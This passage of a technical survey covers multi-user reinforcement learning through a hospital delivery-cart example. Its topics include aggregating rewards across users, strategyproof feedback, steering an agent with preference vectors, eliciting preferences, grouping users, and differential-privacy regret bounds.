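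Comparisons don't reveal the constant in each reward function, because it cancels out when the model subtracts one reward from another. The designer has to choose it, and Zhong and colleagues note that a different constant can lead to a different policy. Adding 1 to Dialysis's values also changed the policy. The size of each reward difference also depends on how consistently someone answers. In this model, a user who picks the better option 95% of the time has a reward difference about three times as large as one who picks it 73% of the time. The sum would treat the first user as caring three times as much, though they might just answer more carefully.

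#### Preferences that form cycles

Some preferences don't fit any reward function. Suppose three wards rank delivery times of 8, 12 and 16 o'clock as follows:

- **Surgery:** 8, 12, 16
- **Maternity:** 12, 16, 8
- **Dialysis:** 16, 8, 12

Of the hospital's three wards, two prefer 8:00 over 12:00, two prefer 12:00 over 16:00, and two prefer 16:00 over 8:00. Whichever time the hospital picks, a majority of the wards prefers another. One person's preferences can also be cyclic.

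For such cases, Zhong and colleagues use a *von Neumann winner*, a way of choosing at random that, on average, does at least as well as any alternative it is compared with. For each pair of options, the agent averages the users' preferences with equal weight. It then treats the choice as a game against an opponent who picks the strongest alternative. Here the solution is to pick each of the three times with probability 1/3, which on average wins half of the comparisons against any fixed time.

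The error again shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The theorem requires a finite number of states and options, and enough data on the pairs that matter. It covers a single choice in each situation, so it doesn't account for how one choice affects later ones.

The von Neumann winner solves the problem of cycles but doesn't protect minorities. With the original three timetables, two wards prefer A to each alternative, so the method picks A every time and Dialysis gets 10% of its deliveries on time.

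#### From stored data to live learning

Zhong and colleagues extend their analysis of reward functions to MDPs, using comparisons of whole episodes, but they assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities, which the cart does not. Mandal and Gan's agent can learn these probabilities, but it receives its rewards as numbers rather than inferring them from comparisons.

Combining the two methods is hard because one is deliberately pessimistic and the other optimistic. A pessimistic cart would avoid a corridor it knows little about and so never collect the missing data, while an optimistic one would try the corridor, possibly to the detriment of a ward whose preferences it has misunderstood. A live learner also has to decide whom to ask, what to ask about, and what to do when preferences change. Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of questions and changing preferences to other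 work, since their analysis uses a fixed set of comparisons from users with stable preferences.

### When people misreport what they want

Once the wards know how the hospital combines their reports, they may have a reason to exaggerate. Under the minimum, the hospital should choose C if the reports are honest. If Surgery claims that B and C are worth 0 to it, A has the highest minimum, and Surgery's true value rises from 0.6 to 1.0. Under the sum, Dialysis can report 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, which makes C win and raises Dialysis's true value from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the product, Surgery can get A by reporting 1, 0.3 and 0.2.

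#### Learning while people operate the robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that works for several people and uses their demonstrations to learn what they want. The robot tries to maximise the group's welfare, but each person cares only about their own reward, so someone may give a misleading demonstration to influence what the robot does later.

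Building on Gibbard's work on voting, Fickinger and colleagues study systems in which each person has a best way to act whatever the others do. They consider cases where people care much less about their reward during the demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards. They prove that a system that doesn't randomise can then have this property only if one person decides everything or the robot has only two courses of action to choose from.

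People have less reason to mislead the robot if they lose reward by doing so. In another version of the game, each person operates the robot T times, choosing among options with fixed rewards that they know. The robot sees their choices but not their rewards, and then acts once. Suppose someone's best option is worth 1 and the next best 0.8. They lose at least 0.2 with each misleading choice, and can gain at most 1 by influencing the robot's single action. If T is above 50 and they mislead the robot more than 10% of the time, they lose more than they could gain.

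That result depends on the robot acting only once after the demonstrations. If the cart made 1,000 deliveries instead, the possible gain would be 1,000 times as large, and by the same argument each person would need more than 50,000 turns.

Honest demonstrations can also leave out information that the robot needs. Surgery and Maternity would always demonstrate A and Dialysis would always demonstrate C, so the robot would never learn that B is a tolerable compromise. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when people always choose their favourite, a robot that first watches and then commits to one option can keep losing welfare at a constant rate. They therefore propose a method that carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which encourages people to reveal their whole ranking. With m options, the best possible welfare is at most √(m log m) times what this method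 achieves, ignoring constants.

#### Charging people for their influence

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use payments to encourage people to report their preferences honestly. Their example shows how someone could otherwise gain by misreporting. One person assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, while everyone else assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The system takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales these to add up to 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the result is the 0.6 and 0.4 they wanted.

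Park and colleagues' mechanism chooses the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. It then charges each person for the effect of their report on the others:

charge to i = others' total distance from the chosen result − smallest total distance they could have had without i

(The printed formula uses person i's own report in both totals, but both sums are over the other people, so it should use theirs.)

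The same idea works for the timetables. If the wards report honestly and the hospital maximizes the sum of their values, it chooses A. Without Surgery, it would choose C, which gives the other two wards a total of 1.1 instead of 1.0, so Surgery pays 0.1. By the same calculation, Maternity pays 0.2 and Dialysis pays nothing. If Dialysis claims values of 0, 0 and 1 to get C, the other wards' total falls from 1.9 to 1.2, so Dialysis pays 0.7. It ends up with 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, compared with 0.1 if it had reported honestly.

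The theorem assumes that each person's satisfaction equals minus the distance between the result and their true opinion, minus the charge. People must therefore be willing to trade a better result for money at a fixed rate. The guarantee covers only people acting alone, so it doesn't prevent two wards from coordinating their reports. Even if everyone is honest, Dialysis still gets timetable A, and the charges the other wards pay don't compensate it.

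#### The limits of honesty without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments often impractical, so they study what is possible without them. They call a method strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Zhong and colleagues' method isn't strategyproof, and in the worst case a single dishonest user can reduce welfare almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

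Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method for n users achieves at most 1/n of the best average welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. For three wards, that is one-third. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and uses the same kind of voting theorem as Fickinger and colleagues. It assumes stored comparisons, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and no other restrictions on what people might want.

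A method can do much better in a particular hospital than in the worst case. One strategyproof method is to pick a ward at random and use its favourite timetable. Here that gives A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, so the average total is 1.9, or 95% of the best. The method does badly when each ward's favourite is useless to the others and a good compromise exists, because it never picks the compromise.

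Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much weight each user gives to each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy pessimistically. Suppose two wards give quiet driving weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and Dialysis gives it 0.9. If Dialysis claims a weight of 5 instead, the median stays at 0.2, while the average would rise from 0.4 to 1.8.

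The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can create small incentives to lie. These incentives shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, as long as each user's comparisons cover all the policies the agent might follow. The theorem also requires that the agent can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. A cart may not be able to do that, since driving faster usually makes more noise. The version for MDPs also requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which the cart can't calculate without the transition probabilities.

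More comparisons don't remove all of the welfare loss, because the median can differ from the average. The part of the bound that covers this difference shrinks only as the number of users grows, roughly as √(d/n), so the bound is weak for three wards. The median also protects the other wards from Dialysis's exaggeration by ignoring how far its weight is from theirs, but it ignores that distance even when Dialysis reports its weight truthfully.

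## Steering the agent towards each person's preferences

Steering means giving the agent a user's preferences so that it changes its behaviour to suit that user, without having to relearn everything. The wards have to share one timetable because it affects them all, but many deliveries are for one person, and for these the cart can drive in the way that suits whoever is waiting.

The preferences usually take the form of a preference vector. The designer names d objectives, each with its own reward, and each user has a weight for every objective:

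reward for a user = w₁ × reward for objective 1 + … + w_d × reward for objective d

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the cart can reach the wards in three ways, and the hospital scores each for speed, quiet and safety from collisions. A score of 0 is the worst the hospital would tolerate and 1 is the best possible. A nurse in Surgery has weights of 0.7 for speed, 0.1 for quiet and 0.2 for safety. A night nurse in Maternity, where babies are asleep, has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

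| Route | Speed | Quiet | Safety | Value to Surgery nurse | Value to Maternity nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.78** | 0.51 |
| Main corridor, slow | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Back corridor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | **0.77** |

The cart drives fast for Surgery and takes the back corridor for Maternity, and only three numbers have to change between the two trips.

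The weights can express trade-offs only between the objectives as the designer defined them. If "speed" means average minutes, no set of weights represents a ten-minute deadline, so the designer would have to add an objective for arriving in time. A weighted sum of averages also leaves out the probability weighting in CPT. Because other people share the risk of a collision, the hospital might set a minimum weight for safety or not let users choose that weight at all.

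### A new preference vector every episode

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study an agent that gets a new preference vector at the start of each episode. The vectors can come in any order, even one that an adversary picks to cause the greatest loss. The agent knows the reward function for each objective but not the transition probabilities. In each episode, it does the following:

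1. Estimate the transition probabilities from counts of what followed each action in each state.
2. Give each action a bonus that shrinks as its count grows.
3. Read the new preference vector and plan backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its weighted reward, plus its bonus, plus the estimated average value of the next state.
4. Act on the plan and add the new observations to the counts.

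The counts don't depend on the preference vector. The lift fails just as often whoever ordered the medicine, so each delivery to Surgery also improves the cart's plans for Maternity, and the cart can use one map of the building for any number of users.

An ordinary Q-table can't be shared in this way, because its entries combine the effects of each route with the current user's preferences. If the two nurses take turns, each entry settles near the average of their two values: 0.645 for the fast trip, 0.695 for the slow one and 0.69 for the back corridor. The cart then drives slowly down the main corridor for both nurses. Surgery loses 0.07 on each delivery and Maternity loses 0.09, and more experience doesn't reduce these losses.

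Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulation with 20 states, 5 actions, 15 objectives and 5,000 episodes with random preferences. Regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for Jin and colleagues' Q-learning method and for the best single policy for everyone. It grew more slowly for the method with the shared map.

*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) proves a general version of this for a simpler problem, in which the agent makes a single choice each round and there are no states. If the objectives conflict, any algorithm that ignores preferences has regret that grows in proportion to time for some users.

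#### What the regret bound contains

Wu and colleagues measure regret against an ideal agent that uses the best policy for each new preference vector. For the better of their two versions, after enough episodes and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

√(min{d, S} × H² × S × A × K)

Each symbol stands for something that makes learning more costly:

- **K, the number of episodes:** regret grows with the square root of K, as in Jin and colleagues' bound.
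- **S × A, states times actions:** the agent has to learn what follows each action in each state.
- **H, the length of an episode:** an error can affect more steps in a longer episode.
- **min{d, S}, the number of objectives or of states, whichever is smaller:** the bonus has to cover estimation errors for every possible preference vector, and more objectives allow more kinds of vector. The factor stops growing at S because a plan's values at a given step consist of only S numbers.

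Moving from one objective to three multiplies the bound by √3, or about 1.7. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. (For one objective, the bound is lower than the loss that Jin and colleagues prove unavoidable. Their problem allows transition probabilities to differ from step to step within an episode, and this one doesn't.)

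For a cart with four states, three actions, two steps and three objectives, the expression comes to 12√K, which is 0.12 per delivery over 10,000 deliveries and 0.06 over 40,000. Driving slowly down the main corridor for everyone would lose an average of 0.08 per delivery, so the bound guarantees an improvement on that compromise only after 22,500 deliveries. The cart may learn much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

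### Exploring before anyone has a preference

A hospital may want the cart to learn the building before serving any users. Wu and colleagues call this *preference-free exploration*. The agent runs nearly the same algorithm with all the weights set to 0 and a slightly larger bonus, so it plans its trips to reach the states and actions it has the least data on. Afterwards it can compute a policy for any preference vector without collecting more data.

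With high probability, every one of those policies is within ε of the best for its vector if the number of exploratory episodes is of the order of

min{d, S} × H³ × S × A / ε²

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many episodes. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least H² in place of H³, and they leave that gap open.

If the agent had to prepare for every possible reward function, the bound would contain S instead of min{d, S}. In a building with 100 states and three objectives, naming the objectives in advance cuts the bound to about a thirtieth of that size. But the cart explores wherever it has the least information, even if people are there.

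### When nobody measured an objective

If the hospital later decides that trips shouldn't pass the dialysis room, the designer can write a reward for this and plan again from the same data, provided the cart recorded its position. The old trips are still useful because Wu and colleagues' exploration method doesn't use the reward functions. With four objectives instead of three, the bound requires a third more episodes for the same guarantee.

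A worse problem arises when the records leave out something a person cares about. A laboratory technician wants the cart to carry blood samples without shaking them, but the cart has no vibration sensor. She prefers the main corridor because the back corridor has an uneven floor. The cart can explain her choices only in terms of speed, quiet and safety, so it infers that she values speed. If the hospital then opens a fast route across a cobbled yard, the cart will send her samples that way. Asking her more questions about the old routes won't correct this, because no combination of the three weights can represent a preference for not shaking the samples.

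### Learning the weights from comparisons

Few people could say how much quiet matters to them as a numerical weight, such as 0.5. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues that people find comparisons easier than scores and answer them more consistently over time. The paper treats each answer as a comparison of two true values with some noise added to both.

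*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the weights by asking users to compare whole policies. The method assumes the agent already knows the environment, or has a good approximation of it, so the questions could follow preference-free exploration. A user prefers one policy to another if its value to her is higher by more than a small threshold ε. Otherwise she says she can't tell them apart.

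The method first computes the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user which of these they like most. The user's choice becomes the benchmark. The method then picks other policies that differ from the benchmark in as many directions as possible and finds how much each is worth compared with it.

A plain comparison shows only which of two policies a person prefers, so the method uses gambles to find out by how much. One outcome of each gamble is to do nothing, which must score 0 on every objective. A cart that stays put makes no noise and hits nobody, so it wouldn't score 0 on those objectives, and this example replaces it with a trip that scores 0 on everything. The Maternity nurse's benchmark is the back corridor, so she is asked to choose between the fast trip every time and a gamble that gives the back corridor with probability α and the zero-score trip otherwise.

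The fast trip is worth 0.51 to her and the gamble α × 0.77. With a threshold of 0.02, the search goes as follows:

| α | Value of the gamble | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.385 | The fast trip |
| 0.75 | 0.578 | The gamble |
| 0.625 | 0.481 | The fast trip |
| 0.6875 | 0.529 | Can't tell |

After four questions, the estimated ratio is 0.69, close to the true ratio of 0.51/0.77 ≈ 0.66. With enough such ratios, one can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

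The total number of questions is on the order of k × log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives. For three objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 25 questions, assuming a base-2 logarithm and a constant of 1. Making the threshold ε ten times smaller adds about ten questions. Most of the work of computing the comparison policies is the same for every user, so adding a user mainly requires her answers.

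#### Wrong weights that still work

Small errors in the ratios can badly distort the weights. The slow trip is almost halfway between the other two on every objective, so asking about it adds little information. For example, if the first ratio is 0.6875 and the second is exactly right, the equations give the Maternity nurse a negative weight on safety.

These weights still rank the three routes correctly, because the routes don't differ enough from one another to expose the error. Shao and colleagues use this fact in their proof, which bounds the loss from choosing the wrong policy rather than the error in the weights. But the weights could lead the cart to choose the wrong route if the building changed. For example, if the hospital opened a safer copy of the back corridor, the cart would avoid it for this nurse.

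The guarantee is also loose. In the version that avoids exponential growth with the number of objectives, k, the loss is at most of the order of k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). For three objectives and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2.3 before multiplying by an unknown constant, although no trip in the example can be worth more than 1. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε can be improved.

#### How people answer

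The search assumes that the user takes probabilities at face value. If the Maternity nurse weighted them by the CPT function for gains, with no other distortion, she would become indifferent at α = 0.86 instead of 0.66. The learner would then estimate that the fast trip is worth 86% as much to her as the back corridor. The search also could not recover from a wrong answer to the first question, because it would never test values above 0.5 again.

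People also need to picture policies before they can compare them. Shao and colleagues compress each policy into at most k + 1 example trips, each with a probability, whose weighted average on every objective exactly matches the policy's. Random samples of trips from two policies could easily contain no crashes, and a user who cares only about safety would then see no difference between the policies. The compressed set keeps the averages but not the spread of outcomes, so a user who dislikes risk may judge the examples differently from the policy itself.

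A hospital could learn the weights from ratings instead. In one of Cao and colleagues' settings, each user rates the separate objectives and gives an overall rating, as in a hotel survey. The agent infers the weights from how the overall rating depends on the others, while it continues to act. In another setting, users reveal their preferences after every choice, whatever the agent chooses, so not knowing them beforehand adds only a fixed amount to the regret, however long the agent runs.

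### Grouping users with similar preferences

These methods start with named objectives and a known or learnable map. Two systems from 2026 instead learn a reward model from stored feedback, without being given the objectives.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a few groups and train one policy for each. Their system, PREC, works in three stages:

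1. It learns a compact description of movement from everybody's recordings, without looking at their feedback.
2. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that person's "good" and "bad" labels, retrains the models and repeats. Labels from outside a group also count a little, with a weight of 0.05, which keeps a small group's model from relying on very few labels.
3. It trains one policy offline with each group's reward model.

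Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 simulated users. Each user was a program that weighed three features, such as energy efficiency and steady posture, and labelled 50 or 100 short clips. In some tests, the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

PREC grouped users better than the alternatives did, especially when there were more groups. The silhouette score, which is at most 1, measures how much closer users are to their own group than to the nearest other one. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27, even though that alternative, unlike PREC, had access to the true features.

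Policies for three or five groups also served users better than a single shared policy or a separate one for each user, whether Kim and colleagues looked at the average user, the worst-off 30% or the geometric mean. The worst-off could still do badly. For the four-legged Ant robot, average satisfaction was 0.468 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.165 among the worst-off 30%. (One number in a comparison with simplified versions of PREC can't be right. For the same robot, the paper gives a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, but a geometric mean is never the larger of the two.)

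Grouping helped because each user gave little feedback. On the one-legged Hopper robot, PREC was clearly better than individual policies when users labelled 10 to 50 clips each. With 500 labels each, individual policies had the highest average and geometric mean. Under the single shared policy, the satisfaction of the worst-off fell sharply as feedback increased from 100 to 500 labels each.

### Finding directions of preference without names

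PREC needs information about which labels came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to do without it in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, though this doesn't settle whether removing names protects anyone's privacy.

The P3L method turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers. For every stored comparison, it subtracts the numbers for the rejected behaviour from those for the preferred one. It then applies *principal component analysis*, a standard technique that finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. One direction might run from slow to fast, for example. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, because some people prefer fast and others slow.

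A new user answers some comparisons, and P3L gives each direction a weight:

weight of direction i ∝ exp(average over her answers of log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a person who cared only about direction i would have given the same answer. If "fast" predicts her answers with a typical probability of 0.8 and "slow" with 0.2, "fast" gets four times the weight. If both predict her answers with a probability of 0.5, they get equal weights and cancel out. Because the formula uses an average, more answers make the weights more reliable but not more extreme.

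Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving, a robot arm, a humanoid and a kitchen. The users were again simulated, and each cared about only one objective, so the tests didn't include anyone who had to balance speed against quiet. New users answered between 15 and 250 questions, depending on the task. The kitchen results compare the anonymous version with one that used identities in training:

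| Number of possible tasks | Correct predictions, with identities | Correct predictions, anonymous | Task success, with identities | Task success, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

With three tasks, the two versions predicted unseen comparisons almost equally well, but the policies from the anonymous version succeeded less than a third as often. Training a policy favours whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward, and a model that gets most ordinary comparisons right can still be wrong about that behaviour. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the policy will drive the cart well.

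The anonymous version did better with the robot arm, where it scored 28.6, compared with 16.7 for a single reward model that treated all users alike. But in the driving task, the single model did best for the user who cared only about avoiding collisions. It scored −6.3, compared with −11.0 for the version with identities and −20.5 for the anonymous version. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the stored data had too few varied examples of careful driving.

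P3L also adapted to users whose objective was missing from the training data. After 30 questions, the anonymous version predicted 94% of their answers correctly for the robot arm and 78% for driving. Fitting the reward is quick, but each new user still needs a newly trained policy, which took seven million training steps for the robot arm. Wu and colleagues' agent only has to plan again on its existing map, but this requires an environment with few enough states to count.

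### One policy each, a few, or one for all

In the cart example, separate policies give the two nurses values of 0.78 and 0.77, a total of 1.55, compared with 1.39 for the best single route for both. The gain from steering has to justify the extra work of checking more policies before anyone relies on them.

Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, which help people with weak or paralysed legs to walk. US regulators require medical exoskeletons to undergo software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and repeating all of this for each user's policy would be a heavy burden.

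For the cart, testing more policies means each one needs more trips. Checking one policy against a 5% limit on failures takes 59 faultless trips, as it did for the lift. With 30 policies, each test must be stricter to keep the total chance of approving a bad one below 5%, so each policy needs 125 faultless trips, or 3,750 in all. Three policies need 80 each, or 240 in all.

Thirty users may need fewer than 30 policies. The cart has only three routes, so checking all three covers every possible preference vector. In a larger environment, a small change in the weights might produce a policy that nobody has tested. Wu and colleagues' simulated environment has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) ways to assign one action to each state, although many of these won't be best for any user.

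The hospital could check a few policies in advance and give each user the one she values most. Suppose it approves only the fast trip and the back corridor. A third user, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, would prefer the slow trip, but she loses only 0.02 by taking the back corridor, which is worth 0.67 to her instead of 0.69. Someone with more unusual preferences could lose much more, as the Ant results suggest, and the hospital can measure that loss only if it has learned that person's weights. Kim and colleagues' results support using a few policies when there are 50 labels from each user, and individual policies when there are 500, if the hospital is able to check them.

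Steering doesn't determine what the agent should do when it serves two users at once. If the cart carries medicine for both nurses on the same trip, it can average their weights to get 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, and it will then choose the slow trip down the main corridor. Because the rewards are weighted sums, averaging the weights is the same as maximising the sum of the nurses' values, which is already a choice of welfare function. To protect whichever nurse is worse off, the cart has to keep their values separate. Neither PREC nor P3L was tested with users who share a trip.

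The designer can sometimes reduce the conflict by describing the objectives more precisely. The Maternity nurse cares about noise only near the babies. If noise in Maternity is a separate objective, the cart can drive fast through the main corridor and slow down before it reaches her ward. Adding a fourth objective increases Wu and colleagues' regret bound by about 15%.

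## What privacy can mean for an agent that learns from people

A cart that learns from one person can reveal something about her to the next person who uses it. In the Q-learning example, a single blocked lift made the cart switch to the ramp. Suppose that blockage delayed the nurse's delivery. The clerk who uses the cart next will see it take the ramp and can guess that her delivery was late, although he never saw her records.

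Differential privacy (DP) limits how much anyone can learn in this way. Two sets of records are *neighbours* if they differ in one person's record. A procedure M that uses some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality holds in both directions. With a small ε, an observer is about as likely to see any given output whether the nurse's delivery was late or on time. The table shows what larger values allow if δ is 0:

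| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | How far an observer's 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 1,000 people and δ = 0.00001, there is a 1% chance that it publishes at least one record.

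In reinforcement learning, one "person" usually means one episode, and her record is the states and rewards she would return in response to any sequence of actions. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021), in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a designer can instead treat all of a returning user's episodes as one record. But if the nurse orders 20 deliveries, changing her record changes 20 episodes, and hiding that change takes more noise. If the designer protects only single episodes, each with privacy parameter ε and δ = 0, the guarantee for her 20 deliveries together weakens to 20ε.

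### Noise and repeated releases

Suppose the hospital publishes how many deliveries have met a blocked lift. Changing one delivery's record changes this count by at most 1, which is the count's *sensitivity*. Random noise can hide a change of that size. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ, Ngo, Vietri and Wu (2022), in *Improved Regret for Differentially Private Exploration in Linear MDP*, use two standard rules. With a sensitivity of 1, they become

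ρ = 1/(2σ²)

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × log(1/δ))

Here ρ is another measure of privacy loss, and log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.48.

Privacy loss accumulates over releases, a property called *composition*. If the hospital publishes a new total every day for 100 days, with fresh noise each time, a delivery from the first day affects all 100 totals. The values of ρ add up to 0.5, and ε rises to 5.3. An observer can average out much of the noise by comparing many totals.

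A learning agent updates its counts constantly, and adding fresh noise to the totals each time would soon exceed any reasonable privacy limit. Many private learners instead use the *binary mechanism*, which adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 deliveries and so on, and builds every total from a few blocks. The total for the first seven deliveries combines a block of four, a block of two and a single delivery. With 1,000 deliveries, each belongs to at most 10 blocks. If the noise in each block has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in any total has a standard deviation of at most 30, and ε for all 1,000 totals together is 1.6. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 30 to every total would give an ε of 5.6.

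Further processing of the noisy counts doesn't raise ε, as long as the hospital doesn't go back to the original records. For example, it can use the counts to plan routes or print them in a newsletter.

### Why ordinary DP defeats personal service

Ordinary differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the agent's actions, including the actions it takes for that person. But those actions have to depend on her data to be useful to her.

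Suppose Surgery and Maternity each place half of the orders, and the cart has to drive to whichever ward ordered. Let p be the probability that it drives to Surgery when Surgery ordered, and q the probability that it drives to Surgery when Maternity ordered. If the name of the ward is part of the protected record and δ is 0, then

p ≤ e^ε × q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p)

Adding these together shows that the cart must go to the wrong ward on at least a fraction 1/(1 + e^ε) of its trips. That is 27% for ε = 1 and 48% for ε = 0.1. Experience can't lower this minimum, because it applies even to a cart that knows the building perfectly. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of deliveries.

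*Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) credits the general result to Shariff and Sheffet, who showed in 2018 that it holds even when the agent makes only one choice for each user.

### Joint and local privacy

*Joint differential privacy* (JDP) avoids the problem by leaving one part of the output out of the guarantee. If U and U′ are sequences of users that differ only in user k, then

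P(actions for everyone but k are in E, given U) ≤ e^ε × P(actions for everyone but k are in E, given U′) + δ

The cart is now allowed to drive to Surgery because Surgery placed an order. But its trips for other people must reveal little about that order, even if all those people compare what they saw.

Designers usually achieve this by splitting the agent's decision into two steps. The agent first computes shared statistics that satisfy ordinary DP, such as noisy counts of blocked lifts, which it could make public. It then combines these statistics with the current user's own data to choose actions for her. Her data affects other people only through the noisy statistics, so the whole agent satisfies JDP.

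*Local differential privacy* (LDP) protects a user from the agent as well. Qiao and Wang (2022) describe how this works in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sends its policy to the user, who carries it out, adds noise to the record of what happened, and sends back only the noisy version.

That would suit an app on the nurse's own phone. But the cart itself observes the trip, so its onboard computer would have to add the noise before reporting to the hospital's server, and the nurse would have to trust that computer.

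| | Ordinary DP | JDP | LDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | One user's states and rewards | One user's states and rewards | One user's states and rewards |
| From whom | Anyone who sees the agent's actions | All other users, even if they cooperate | Everyone who receives her report, including the agent |
| In which output | All actions | All actions except those for that user | The report she sends |
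| Whom she must trust | The agent | The agent | Her own device |

### What each kind costs

Adding noise locally makes learning much slower. Take the lift that fails 10% of the time, and suppose the hospital estimates this rate from n deliveries. It can add noise with a standard deviation of 10 once to the total, or add that much to each delivery's report. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

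| Deliveries | Chance alone | Added by noise in the total | Added by noise in each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 |

As the hospital collects more data, the error from noise in the total shrinks faster than the error from chance and eventually hardly matters. The error from noise in each report shrinks at the same rate as the error from chance, so it stays about 33 times as large.

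Regret follows the same pattern. Chowdhury and Zhou's learner plans from counts and exploration bonuses, much as Wu and colleagues' agent does, but a "privatizer" first adds noise to the counts, with a bound on the resulting error. The learner uses larger bonuses to allow for that error. It can satisfy JDP or LDP, depending on whether the noise is added centrally or in each user's report.

Qiao and Wang improved on this by basing the bonus on how much the estimated value of the next state varies. They also made sure that the noisy transition probabilities add up to 1, which earlier versions did not. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their regret bounds are

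JDP: √(SAH²T) + S²AH³/ε

LDP: √(SAH²T) + S²A√(H⁵T)/ε

The symbols have the same meaning as in Jin and colleagues' bounds. The first term is the loss without privacy, and it matches the lower bound they proved. Under JDP, privacy adds an amount that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Under LDP, the added loss grows as fast as the original one. With ε = 1, the formulas give:

| | Small cart problem: 4 states, 3 actions, 2 steps | Larger building: 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps |
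|---|---|---|
| Loss without privacy | 9.8√K | 1,789√K |
| Added under JDP | 384 | 320 million |
| Added under LDP | 384√K | 320 million × √K |
| Episodes before the JDP addition is the smaller term | 1,500 | 32 billion |

Qiao and Wang describe privacy under JDP as free in the limit of very many steps. That limit is within reach for the small problem, but the larger building would need 32 billion deliveries, more than any hospital will ever see. In that building, the JDP bound falls below the most the cart could possibly lose only after about 16 million deliveries. A real cart might do much better, but these bounds don't guarantee it.

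According to *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (Lu, Gajane and colleagues, 2026), Garcelon and colleagues proved that LDP unavoidably multiplies the agent's regret, so the difference between JDP and LDP isn't only due to weak proofs.

### Private learning without a table

These bounds need a table with an entry for every state. If the cart uses camera images, it has too many states for that, and it has to choose a formula for its Q-values from a set of candidates. He and Zhou give the first regret bound under JDP for a broad class of such problems. Their algorithm divides the K episodes into batches of B and does the following at the start of each batch:

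1. Give each candidate a score, which is higher if the candidate predicts a high value for the starting state and lower if it fits the past episodes badly. The reward for a high predicted value encourages exploration.
2. Choose a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score).
3. Follow the best policy according to that candidate until the batch ends.

The random choice in step 2 is called the *exponential mechanism*. If two candidates score 10 and 8, the better one is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen with β = 1, but only 1.2 times as likely with β = 0.1. Stronger privacy requires a smaller β. With more data, the scores of good and bad candidates move further apart, so the choice becomes more reliable.

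Updating the policy in batches of B episodes limits how much privacy loss accumulates across updates. Data from the first episode then influences at most K/B random choices, rather than the K it would influence if the agent updated after every episode. With 100 updates and δ = 0.00001, each update may use about 1/96 of the total ε.

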